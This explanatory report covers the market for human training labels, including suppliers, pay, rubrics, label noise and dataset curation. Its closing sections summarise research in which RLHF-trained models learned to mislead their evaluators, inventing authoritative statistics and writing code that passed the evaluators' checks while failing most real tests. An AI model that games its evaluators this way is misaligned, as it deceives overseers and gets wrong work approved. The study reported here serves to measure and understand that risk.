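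Scale AI found labellers for OpenAI's summarisers, InstructGPT and PRM800K. It began with a large workforce doing simple labelling of text and images, and gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. OpenAI nevertheless came to rely more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, and Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startups Meta deal* (2025) describes the end of its relationship with Scale AI. Surge AI, another large supplier, runs a platform called Data Annotation Tech and advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals among its workers, but such advertisements don't show who produced a particular label.

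Suppliers often serve competing developers, which causes friction. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor wants Chinese model developers as customers. According to Kulikova in the Russian outlet RB.RU, the founders of Scale AI and a smaller rival, Micro1, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, while Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

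### Recruitment and pay

One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had lost her career in content marketing to AI. She interviewed on camera with an AI named Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, provided she signed a contract, underwent a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She has since applied for dozens of Mercor projects and been given three.

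The firm also approaches people who have not applied. In November 2026 it invited a science journalist by email to write prompts and reference answers and to grade models' output (Horgan, 2026, *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*).

Pay varies enormously by field. Some of the figures below come from Bloomberg's reporting, which Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026) relayed. The screenwriters' rate comes from a social media comment that a television writer quotes in the essay *I Work in Hollywood*.

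| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up chief executives and venture capitalists, for Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | Slashdot |
| Civil rights lawyers | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Screenwriters, for Mercor | $150 | *I Work in Hollywood* |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Copywriters, for Mercor | From $45 | Dzieza |
| People tagging Instagram videos, for Mercor | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |

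Most of these are advertised rates, and even a high rate brings in little if there are few hours of work. Of the four journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, the two who worked for Meta and xAI earned more than they had from journalism. The other two, one of whom received a commission for each task, usually earned less.

### Ideal answers and grading criteria

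On Katya's first project, hundreds of people invented prompts, wrote the ideal answer to each and then listed in detail what made it ideal. Such a list is called a rubric. Writing a prompt, its answer and its rubric could take several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. The ideal answer, or "golden output", is a demonstration of the kind InstructGPT's contractors wrote. The rubric is a different kind of label because it records a standard instead of a judgement about a particular answer.

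Dzieza attributes the demand for rubrics to the weaknesses of earlier training. Models trained on graded answers had learned to sound smart but were too unreliable to be useful, except in software engineering, where a program could check whether code worked. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write something like a test for work that cannot be checked automatically, such as financial analysis or advertising copy.

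On many projects, workers write rubrics only for requests that a current model gets wrong, which they call stumpers. OpenAI's earlier PRM800K project similarly concentrated on convincing wrong solutions. In one elaborate kind of stumper project, a team of lawyers or consultants spends days inventing the emails, forecasts and slide decks of a fictional company. A second team then looks for tasks in this material that the model cannot do, and writes rubrics for them. OpenAI has also asked contractors for real documents from past jobs, along with the manager's original request, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*.

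Questions that stump a model get harder to find as models improve. A linguist who had been submitting three or four rubrics a week struggled to submit even one by late 2025, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended.

It is unclear how much of the trade has moved to rubrics. Lambert describes prompts and difficult tasks as the main use of human data today besides comparisons. But people still rate ordinary answers for Project Lily, and Anthropic still lists choosing between answers first among its paid workers' tasks.

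### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric for the question about the blue sky might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Attributes the colour to air scattering sunlight | 4 |
| States that blue light scatters more than red | 4 |
| Uses only one sentence | 2 |
| Claims that the sky reflects the sea | −5 |

During reinforcement learning, a judge model checks each of the policy's answers against the criteria. A simple reward is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total, here 10. Answer A, about Rayleigh scattering, meets the first three criteria and scores 1.0. Answer B, in which light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff", gets only the points for length and scores 0.2. A third answer that gives the right explanation but adds that the sky also reflects the sea scores 0.5. If the policy generated these three answers, the leave-one-out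 method described earlier would give them advantages of 0.65, −0.55 and −0.10. Training would then make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely.

No labeller has to read these answers. Unlike comparisons, the rubric works equally well on answers from a later policy, but it stops being useful once every answer gets full marks.

A mistake in a rubric has a much larger effect than a mistaken comparison. If the writer adds two points for using the term "Rayleigh scattering", the judge will reward the term in every answer to that prompt, even if the user is six years old. A prompt may have only one rubric and no other labels to outweigh a mistake, so the main protection is the reviewer who checks the rubric before delivery. Omissions matter too, because the policy gets no reward for a quality that the rubric leaves out.

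### One contract, week by week

Lambert describes how a developer buys comparisons, using the example of a small contract worth about $500,000. The developer first has to find a supplier with labellers available. Suppliers favour large or famous customers, and often discount the first batches to win repeat business. The two then agree on detailed instructions covering priorities and awkward cases. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, the developer has to book labellers weeks ahead.

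Labels then arrive in weekly batches for about six weeks. In the first weeks, the developer reads the labels, finds where labelers have misunderstood the task, and narrows down what it wants. By week four or five, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

Developers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. Suppose the instructions ask lawyers to prefer concise answers, and in the first batch some lawyers choose the shorter of two answers even when it omits a citation. If the developer then explains that citations matter more, some of the first batch will contradict the later labels, and a reward model trained on both would learn a mixture of the two standards. Relabelling those pairs would take money that could buy labels on the newest model's answers. Meta's character team, by contrast, kept its instructions nearly constant and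 found that labels from earlier months still helped.

A developer without working training code cannot test each batch in time to correct the next. It also cannot easily postpone the remaining deliveries, because the supplier has scheduled its workers. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks still collecting comparisons of answers from models they do not trust. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used in a final model. Suppliers are partly to blame, because in several cases they delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

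### Sudden stops and falling pay

Uncertainty about what data a model needs affects the workers too. People across the industry described the same pattern to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from chemists. Work stops while the developer trains on the first batch. If the developer then asks for something slightly different, each task may take longer than the supplier allowed for in its price, so the supplier cuts pay or asks people to work faster. The developer may also end the project because it has enough data, or keep only the organic chemists.

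Katya's first project paused two days after she started and ended within the week. On a later project, she had to stump the model as well as write rubrics, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, then invited thousands of them to do the same job for $16. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. The new project had no support channels and no visible team leaders.

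Workers on Surge AI's platform sometimes learn they have lost their jobs only when they log in and find no tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Scale AI's platform Outlier and its competitors, also reports reduced pay for overtime.

A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can extend, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. A senior employee at another large data company said that developers tell their suppliers little, so the suppliers tell workers little. Some workers do well. Dzieza met a playwright earning $10,000 a month, and Katya enjoyed her first project. Three class-action lawsuits allege that Mercor treats people as independent contractors while controlling them like employees.

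Some complaints are relevant to the accuracy of the labels. Lawyers, designers and scientists told Dzieza that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions. One worker who asked for guidance got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the caption "Use your judgment." Mercor's workers often do not know which company will use their labels, or what for, so when instructions conflict they have little to help them decide which to follow. OpenAI's summarisation team, by contrast, had answered its labellers' questions directly.

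### Labellers who ask a chatbot

Every large data company forbids its workers to use AI, because it sells human expertise. Workers use it anyway, and contractors told Cox that this happens constantly and that supervisors dismiss people for it all the time. One former contractor showed him what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. These accounts don't show how common the practice is, because the dismissals include only workers whom reviewers caught.

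Reviewers on OpenAI's projects are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and unusually fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell workers what made them suspicious, in case the workers learn to hide it, so someone wrongly suspected because of their writing style gets no explanation. The method works better for rubrics and written answers than for comparisons, where workers only select an answer and leave no writing to examine.

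In one case, time pressure seems to have led directly to chatbot use. A retail specialist's time limit for each stumper fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they could not answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

That breached the rules but may not have spoiled the data. If the model fails on the prompt and an expert writes a sound rubric for it, the prompt is still useful. A chatbot-written rubric is more worrying, because the developer paid for a professional's standards and got a chatbot's. Cox and Dzieza both mention model collapse, the gradual decline of models trained on AI-generated text. But labels from a model are not inherently bad, since Anthropic and DeepSeek have openly used AI feedback with good results. When chatbot use is hidden, the developer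 cannot tell which labels came from people or check the chatbot's tendencies before training on its labels.

### Careless, hostile and borrowed labels

Another contractor told Cox that they ignored the answers and chose at random, or picked the worst one to sabotage training. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. Judging by the Bradley–Terry formula, this doubt is mostly justified for comparisons.

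Suppose 60% of careful labellers prefer a short, correct answer to a longer, vaguer one. In an invented and deliberately severe case, careful labellers supply only 70% of the labels:

| Source of the other 30% of labels | Labels for the correct answer | Resulting score gap |
|---|---|---|
| More careful labellers | 60% | +0.41 |
| People choosing at random | 57% | +0.28 |
| People reversing their honest choice | 54% | +0.16 |
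| One chatbot that always prefers the longer answer | 42% | −0.32 |

Random choices shrink the gap but leave the correct answer ahead, and so does sabotage if the saboteurs are a minority. A developer can partly make up for a smaller gap by lowering β. The chatbot's systematic error, though unintended, puts the wrong answer ahead.

A rubric protects much less against a hostile or careless worker, especially in a narrow subject, where a reviewer from another field may not notice a mistake.

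### Do better pay and expertise improve accuracy?

Katya suspected that the cut to $16 an hour was an experiment in how little Mercor could pay "without jeopardizing the data". Because the job stayed the same, Mercor or Meta could have compared the accuracy of the tags before and after the cut. The comparison would have been rough, since workers lost their support channels at the same time and those who accepted the lower rate may have differed from those who left. A better test would randomly assign pay and time limits to workers labelling the same items, some with known answers.

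The nearest comparison is OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, which paid labellers by the hour. They agreed with researchers far more often than the 2019 labellers had, but so much else had changed that nobody can say how much the pay mattered. Workers paid by the hour are still under pressure to rush if they also have a target time. A television producer who worked for Mercor switched off the monitoring software while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over. If others do the same, the recorded times are too short and make unrealistic targets look achievable.

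The evidence for expertise is also indirect. Llama 2 reports that the choice of supplier mattered, but does not trace the difference to the workers' qualifications or pay. InstructGPT's screened labellers agreed with one another no more often than its unscreened ones, but this is weak evidence about a lawyer's rubric, since agreement on everyday requests does not require legal knowledge. A lawyer can recognise an invented precedent that most people would miss, which is a plausible reason to pay $400 an hour, though even a qualified lawyer may not have enough time to look for one.

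## Open preference datasets and the trade between size and care

Suppliers such as Mercor and Surge AI sell labels to private customers, so outsiders can rarely check them. But anyone can look for mistakes in a public dataset, relabel a sample, or train reward models on selected parts and compare the results. Researchers have used public datasets to study the choice between more labels and better ones, which every buyer of labels faces.

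### Ten thousand careful pairs

NVIDIA favoured care over size in its HelpSteer2 dataset (2024), which has only about 10,000 pairs of answers, compared with roughly 160,000 in Anthropic's HH dataset. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness ratings were far apart, up to two more people rated the answer. NVIDIA then averaged the three ratings that were closest together, and discarded about a tenth of the answers because even those three differed too much. Keeping only the closest ratings automatically raises measured agreement, so agreement in the finished dataset overstates how well the labellers agreed at first.

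HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) is about four times as large and consists of comparisons. It adds science, programming and languages other than English, for which NVIDIA used labellers with the relevant skills.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested many open reward models on seven benchmarks, which mostly check whether a model scores the better answer higher. The models included one from NVIDIA, trained on HelpSteer2 data, and several from the researchers' own company, Skywork AI.

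| Reward model | Parameters | Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 70 billion | About 10,000 | 71.6 |
| Skywork, first generation | 27 billion | About 80,000 | 71.2 |
| Skywork, first generation | 8 billion | About 80,000 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 26 million | 85.8 |

NVIDIA's model did about as well as one trained on eight times as many pairs, though NVIDIA's was larger, which may have helped. The last two rows are a fairer test of the data, because both models started from Llama 3.1 8B. The newer model scored almost 17 points higher, which shows that a very large dataset can be worth having, at least after cleaning like Skywork's.

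### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and called the collection SynPref-40M. Far too many pairs for people to check, they came with labels of very uneven quality. The researchers cleaned them in two stages. The first combined people and language models in a loop:

1. A language model described each pair. It recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need, and a short guideline for judging this particular pair.
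2. People checked a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers called these labels "gold".
3. The researchers trained a reward model on "silver" pairs, which language models had labelled, and tested it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar unchecked pairs, taking more where the reward model had done badly.
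5. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, after reading the most similar gold pairs as examples. Each model judged a pair repeatedly, and the researchers combined the verdicts.

In step 4, the number of similar pairs the researchers retrieve depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the reward model is wrong and they retrieve eight pairs. Otherwise they retrieve 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. In the blue sky example, the reward model gave the labeller's choice 82%, so they would retrieve only two pairs. PRM800K's researchers had chosen solutions on a similar principle.

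After eight rounds, the first stage had produced about a million pairs. The second stage processed the other tens of millions without people. If the reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the researchers kept the pair as it was. If not, the language models judged it, again guided by gold examples. The researchers also trained a second reward model only on human-checked pairs. About 5 million pairs needed no new labelling because their original labels agreed with the second reward model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

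This left 26 million pairs, with 14 million set aside. Many of the discarded pairs seem to have been labelled backwards. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

This method keeps labels that a reward model already rates as plausible. That should remove many random mistakes, but labels that reflect a bias shared by the reward models and the judges could pass every check. At least one common bias, favouring style over substance, did become weaker. On the hardest part of a test in which style and substance point to different answers, the new model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for the first-generation Skywork model of the same size.

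### Separating curation from quantity

Liu and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from curation or size, using an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. When the added data was curated, scores kept rising as the set grew, and a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

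The researchers also tested the parts of the first stage, using only its first round. When language models filtered the pairs without human examples, the average score rose by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. Adding similar gold examples to their prompts gave a further 0.9 points. Human curation gave 2.3, although it left fewer pairs than no filtering.

A separate experiment varied the help that labellers received. The same people labelled three similar groups of pairs under different conditions.

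| What the labellers had | Change in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| The model-written description and guideline as well | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | +3.2 |

The three groups had differed by up to 0.6 points before curation, so the first result could be noise, but the last is too large for that. This experiment shows that the same labellers can produce much more useful labels in better working conditions. Recording only a choice between two answers, as many datasets do, was barely worth the cost.

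OpenAI's summarisation team gained nothing by discarding doubtful labels, but it had already trained and screened its labellers. Skywork started from a mix of public data, much of it labelled by models, and could gain more by filtering.

Higher scores on these benchmarks do not guarantee a better policy. Liu and colleagues found that as models' scores on RewardBench, the oldest of the seven, rose from about 80 to over 90, their scores on the other benchmarks did not consistently improve.

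### What a 39% noise estimate measures

Some estimates of label error in public datasets are alarming. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked five of these datasets with Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels. In general, a model learns from part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest, and Cleanlab flags an example when the model confidently predicts a label different from the one given.

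| Dataset | Who labelled it | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HH | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a model | 118,251 | 1.4% |

The HelpSteer in the table is NVIDIA's first dataset of that name, not HelpSteer2. SHP takes its preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

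A flag means that a label didn't match a model's prediction. The label may be wrong, but the model may also be wrong, or the example may be unusual. Flags in HH may also come from how comparisons were turned into labels for single answers. Pan and colleagues study reward models that judge one answer at a time, and their 321,600 examples are about twice the number of comparisons in HH, so they seem to have split each pair into one good answer and one bad one. But the labeller only said which answer was better. An excellent answer that narrowly lost would be labelled bad, and a model that judged it alone could reasonably rate it as good.

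The three datasets with low figures contain ratings on absolute scales, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, whereas HH and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. This difference may explain much of the pattern in the table, so the estimates may reflect the type of label as much as the care of the labellers.

Anthropic's results also make it unlikely that 39% of HH's labels are random mistakes. If they were, even a perfect reward model could predict only 61% of the labels. Anthropic's model reached 74% on helpfulness comparisons from the project's first phase.

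Labellers and Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which gives a rough alternative estimate. If both made independent mistakes at the same rate, that rate would be about 25%. Even this probably overstates carelessness, because many pairs were close to ties and had no clearly right label.

Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how much data their training method should ignore. For HH, it would ignore 39%, including many labels that a comparison loss could have used.

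### Accurate labels on poor answers

A model may learn little from a correct label if both answers are bad. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how much the answers themselves matter. They collected five answers to each of about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback and had a reward model rank them from best to worst. They then used DPO to train copies of one 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings of these answers. They scored each copy by how often its answers beat GPT-4's, as judged by a language model and adjusted for length.

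| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

The model's win rate was 12.7% before this training. Improving the preferred answer added almost 11 points, while changing the rejected answer shifted the rate by about 3. In another test, the researchers kept the preferred answers the same and widened the quality gap by choosing worse rejected ones. This added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

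The mathematics of DPO helps to explain this. If preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, the best policy is

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × [share among preferred / share among rejected]^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and A makes up 60% of the preferred answers and 40% of the rejected ones. The policy gives A 69% of the time with β at 1, and almost always with β at 0.1. The policy can therefore do better than the average preferred answer, but the data doesn't directly train it to give an answer better than any in the set. This qualifies *Llama 2*'s argument that training on comparisons escapes the limits of the people or models who write the examples.

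Raising the quality of the preferred answers mostly improved conversation. Scores on school mathematics and on following precise instructions did not rise steadily with quality, although the paper describes an increase on every test.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, reached a similar conclusion with answers from 17 open models, which a language model scored from 0 to 9. They compared pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 with pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less, keeping the differences between the answers similar. DPO on the high-scoring pairs gave results that averaged 9.35 points higher across six benchmarks than DPO on the low-scoring pairs. Score differences of 2 or 3 within a pair worked best. Benchmark results were 1.3 points lower with a difference of 1 and 5.4 points lower with a difference of 4 or more.

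Even with good preferred answers, training hardly improved the model when every preferred answer came from other models and every rejected one came from the model being trained. He and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise an answer's source instead of what made the answer good.

They also found that detailed instructions made a model judge's scores less useful for training. Training on scores from a short request to rate one answer gave an average of 43.5 on their benchmarks, compared with 40.3 when the judge was asked to compare two answers under detailed guidelines. Skywork's human labellers, by contrast, did better with guidelines written for each pair.

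Both studies used models to score quality, and other models judged many of the results, so a shared bias toward some style could exaggerate the effect. Still, a developer paying people to choose between two bad answers should probably improve the answers first.

### More than one acceptable answer

All these methods assume that each pair has a right label, which may be false on questions of values and taste. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden Consensus* that PRISM, which collected the judgements of 1,500 people from 75 countries, showed that preferences about models' answers are subjective and depend on context. They argue that combining everyone's labels into one score hides legitimate differences. For example, one person may reasonably say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore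 to form Malaysia.

In one study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts about local life. Three people marked each of the three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A system that kept only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The percentage shows that people often accept several answers, which a forced choice would conceal, but it doesn't show that their reasons were cultural. The evidence for cultural reasons comes from the explanations participants wrote.

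An ordinary reward model also retains the minority's view, but strong optimisation can largely remove it from the policy's answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, and the reference model gives both equally often. With β at 1, the best policy gives them 60% and 40% of the time, matching people's preferences. With β at 0.1, which means stronger optimisation, it gives the more popular answer 98% of the time.

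### Labels without a settled preference

Individual people are also inconsistent in their own judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels record no real preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

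Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 cases, or 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers distinguish between these cases because a routine greeting gives people little to have a preference about, whereas a neutral answer on a controversial subject can seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

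They sorted 44 exact repeats with inconsistent ratings this way and classed 57% as showing no underlying preference. Because they chose only inconsistent cases, this percentage does not measure how common such labels are overall.

If nobody has a preference between two greetings, random labels do little harm in a comparison dataset, because the reward model correctly learns a gap of about zero. Wording that pushes many people the same way is a more serious problem. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One labeller gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

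### A bias from working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers' working conditions could also cause systematic error. Labellers who work for long periods under stress or with distressing material might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together.

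Training could amplify a small shift in the labels, as it can with sycophancy. Suppose two answers would normally get equal support, but 20% of labels come from strained workers, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one. Support for that answer rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, to 53%. The reward model then scores it 0.12 higher than the other. With β at 0.1, training would move a policy from giving the two answers equally often to giving the comforting one 77% of the time.

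Shared conditions also make labels less independent. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and their labels have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers.

All these numbers are illustrative. The evidence that the work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has measured whether strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a developer could use its own records to test whether labellers' choices drift as they see more distressing material.

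### Filter disagreement or keep it?

The practical case for filtering is that a majority vote among five labellers gives a 3–2 split the same weight as a unanimous choice. To avoid this, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first estimate each labeller's reliability and each pair's most likely true label together. Reliable labellers are those who tend to match the likely labels, which in turn depend on what reliable labellers chose. They then drop pairs that look like ties and give the remaining contested pairs less weight in training. If all five labellers are equally reliable, a 3–2 pair gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous one 0.88.

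They tested this with three training methods and two models on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 people, and on a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps the disagreements. Thirty-two of the 36 scores improved, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. On HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO left both models worse than before training on most measures, so learning equally from every pair can harm a model.

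But the reliability-based method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, up from about 12% under simple voting, and removed them. The benchmarks measure which answers a single judge prefers on average, so they cannot show whether the model became worse for people whose views were in the removed pairs. Requiring agreement also does not always help. Meta's character team had found little difference between training on unanimous pairs and training on one label per pair.

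When Ghafouri and colleagues removed PluriHarms labellers with inconsistent ratings, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent labellers rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. The researchers see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. The difference could also come partly from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter would then select strict labellers as well as careful ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

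Filtering makes most sense for questions with a checkable answer, where a minority view is usually a mistake. On questions of value, asking the same person again is a more useful test than checking whether people agree. Someone who gives a different answer a week later probably has no settled preference. If two people disagree and each repeats their original answer, their preferences are probably settled, although they may understand a word such as "helpful" differently. Most public datasets cannot support this test because labellers seldom judged the same answer twice. HelpSteer2 does not identify which labeller gave which rating, so Huang and colleagues had to use each rating's position in the file as a stand-in for the labeller's identity.

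## When labellers cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one

When a labeller picks a wrong answer because it looks better than the right one, the mistake is harder to notice than a lack of settled preference, which leads labellers to contradict themselves. Asking the labeller again a week later would not help, because someone who found a false argument convincing will probably find it convincing again.

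### Why judging may be enough

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, so labellers can train a model to do a task they cannot do themselves. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 robot experiments and InstructGPT, argued that judging work is generally easier than producing it. Football fans can tell which team is winning without being able to play at that level, and buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Most computer scientists also believe that solutions to a large class of problems are much easier to check than to find.

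One of Leike's examples is peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours judging it. Two committees still reach the same decision on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, though they would agree 62.5% of the time if each accepted a random quarter of papers. Corrected for chance as before, the agreement rate is 39%, close to the 37% for two labellers of Reddit summaries in 2020.

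Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a modest ability to judge answers could be enough. If labellers compare a right and a wrong answer to a hard question and choose the right one 60% of the time, the reward model scores right answers 0.41 higher than wrong ones. If the policy was right 20% of the time and β is 0.1, training raises its accuracy to 94%, according to the exact solution given earlier, even if few of the labellers could have answered the question themselves. But if they choose the right answer only 45% of the time, the same training lowers the policy's accuracy to 3%. High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this, because labellers can do well on easy questions and still push the policy towards wrong answers on hard ones.

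Leike listed some exceptions to his principle. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Answers designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. He also thought finding a hidden flaw in a program without running it could be harder than rewriting the program from scratch.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what RLHF does when answers are hard to judge. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could compare the answers people approved with the correct ones.

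In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, and people with no time limit had already established the right answers. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs for problems from a collection called APPS. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

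The researchers trained the models with PPO. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on judgements people had made of similar arguments without a time limit, and a general one, trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did.

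Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the reading questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

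| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the model's mistakes had become more convincing.

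The untrained model also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the model invented authoritative-sounding statistics and stuck to one side of the argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set.

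### Time, skill and effort

Evaluators had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, which would take an ordinary reader about a quarter of an hour. The time limit may explain why they made so many mistakes even before training. It cannot by itself explain why they made more mistakes afterwards, because the limit stayed the same, but with more time they might have seen through the better arguments. Many labellers also work under time pressure, and Wen and colleagues note that people who rate chatbots online may spend only a minute on an answer.

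Carelessness does not seem to explain the increase either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. But the researchers did not compare evaluators of different ability, and ten students are a small sample of programmers.

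### How persuasive mistakes could spread

One round of labels can make the next less reliable, as an example based on the measured approval rates shows. Suppose 5% of a policy's wrong answers come with a polished argument and the rest with a clumsy one. Labellers approve 65% of the polished wrong answers and 41% of the clumsy ones, so a reward model trained on these labels scores the polished ones 0.98 higher. With β at 0.2, training raises the polished share of wrong answers from 5% to 88%. In the next round, labellers approve 62% of wrong answers, up from 42%.

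Fresh labels helped Anthropic and Meta keep up with a changing policy, but in this example the fresh labels are worse than the old ones. Wen and colleagues trained for only one round, so they did not observe this cycle.

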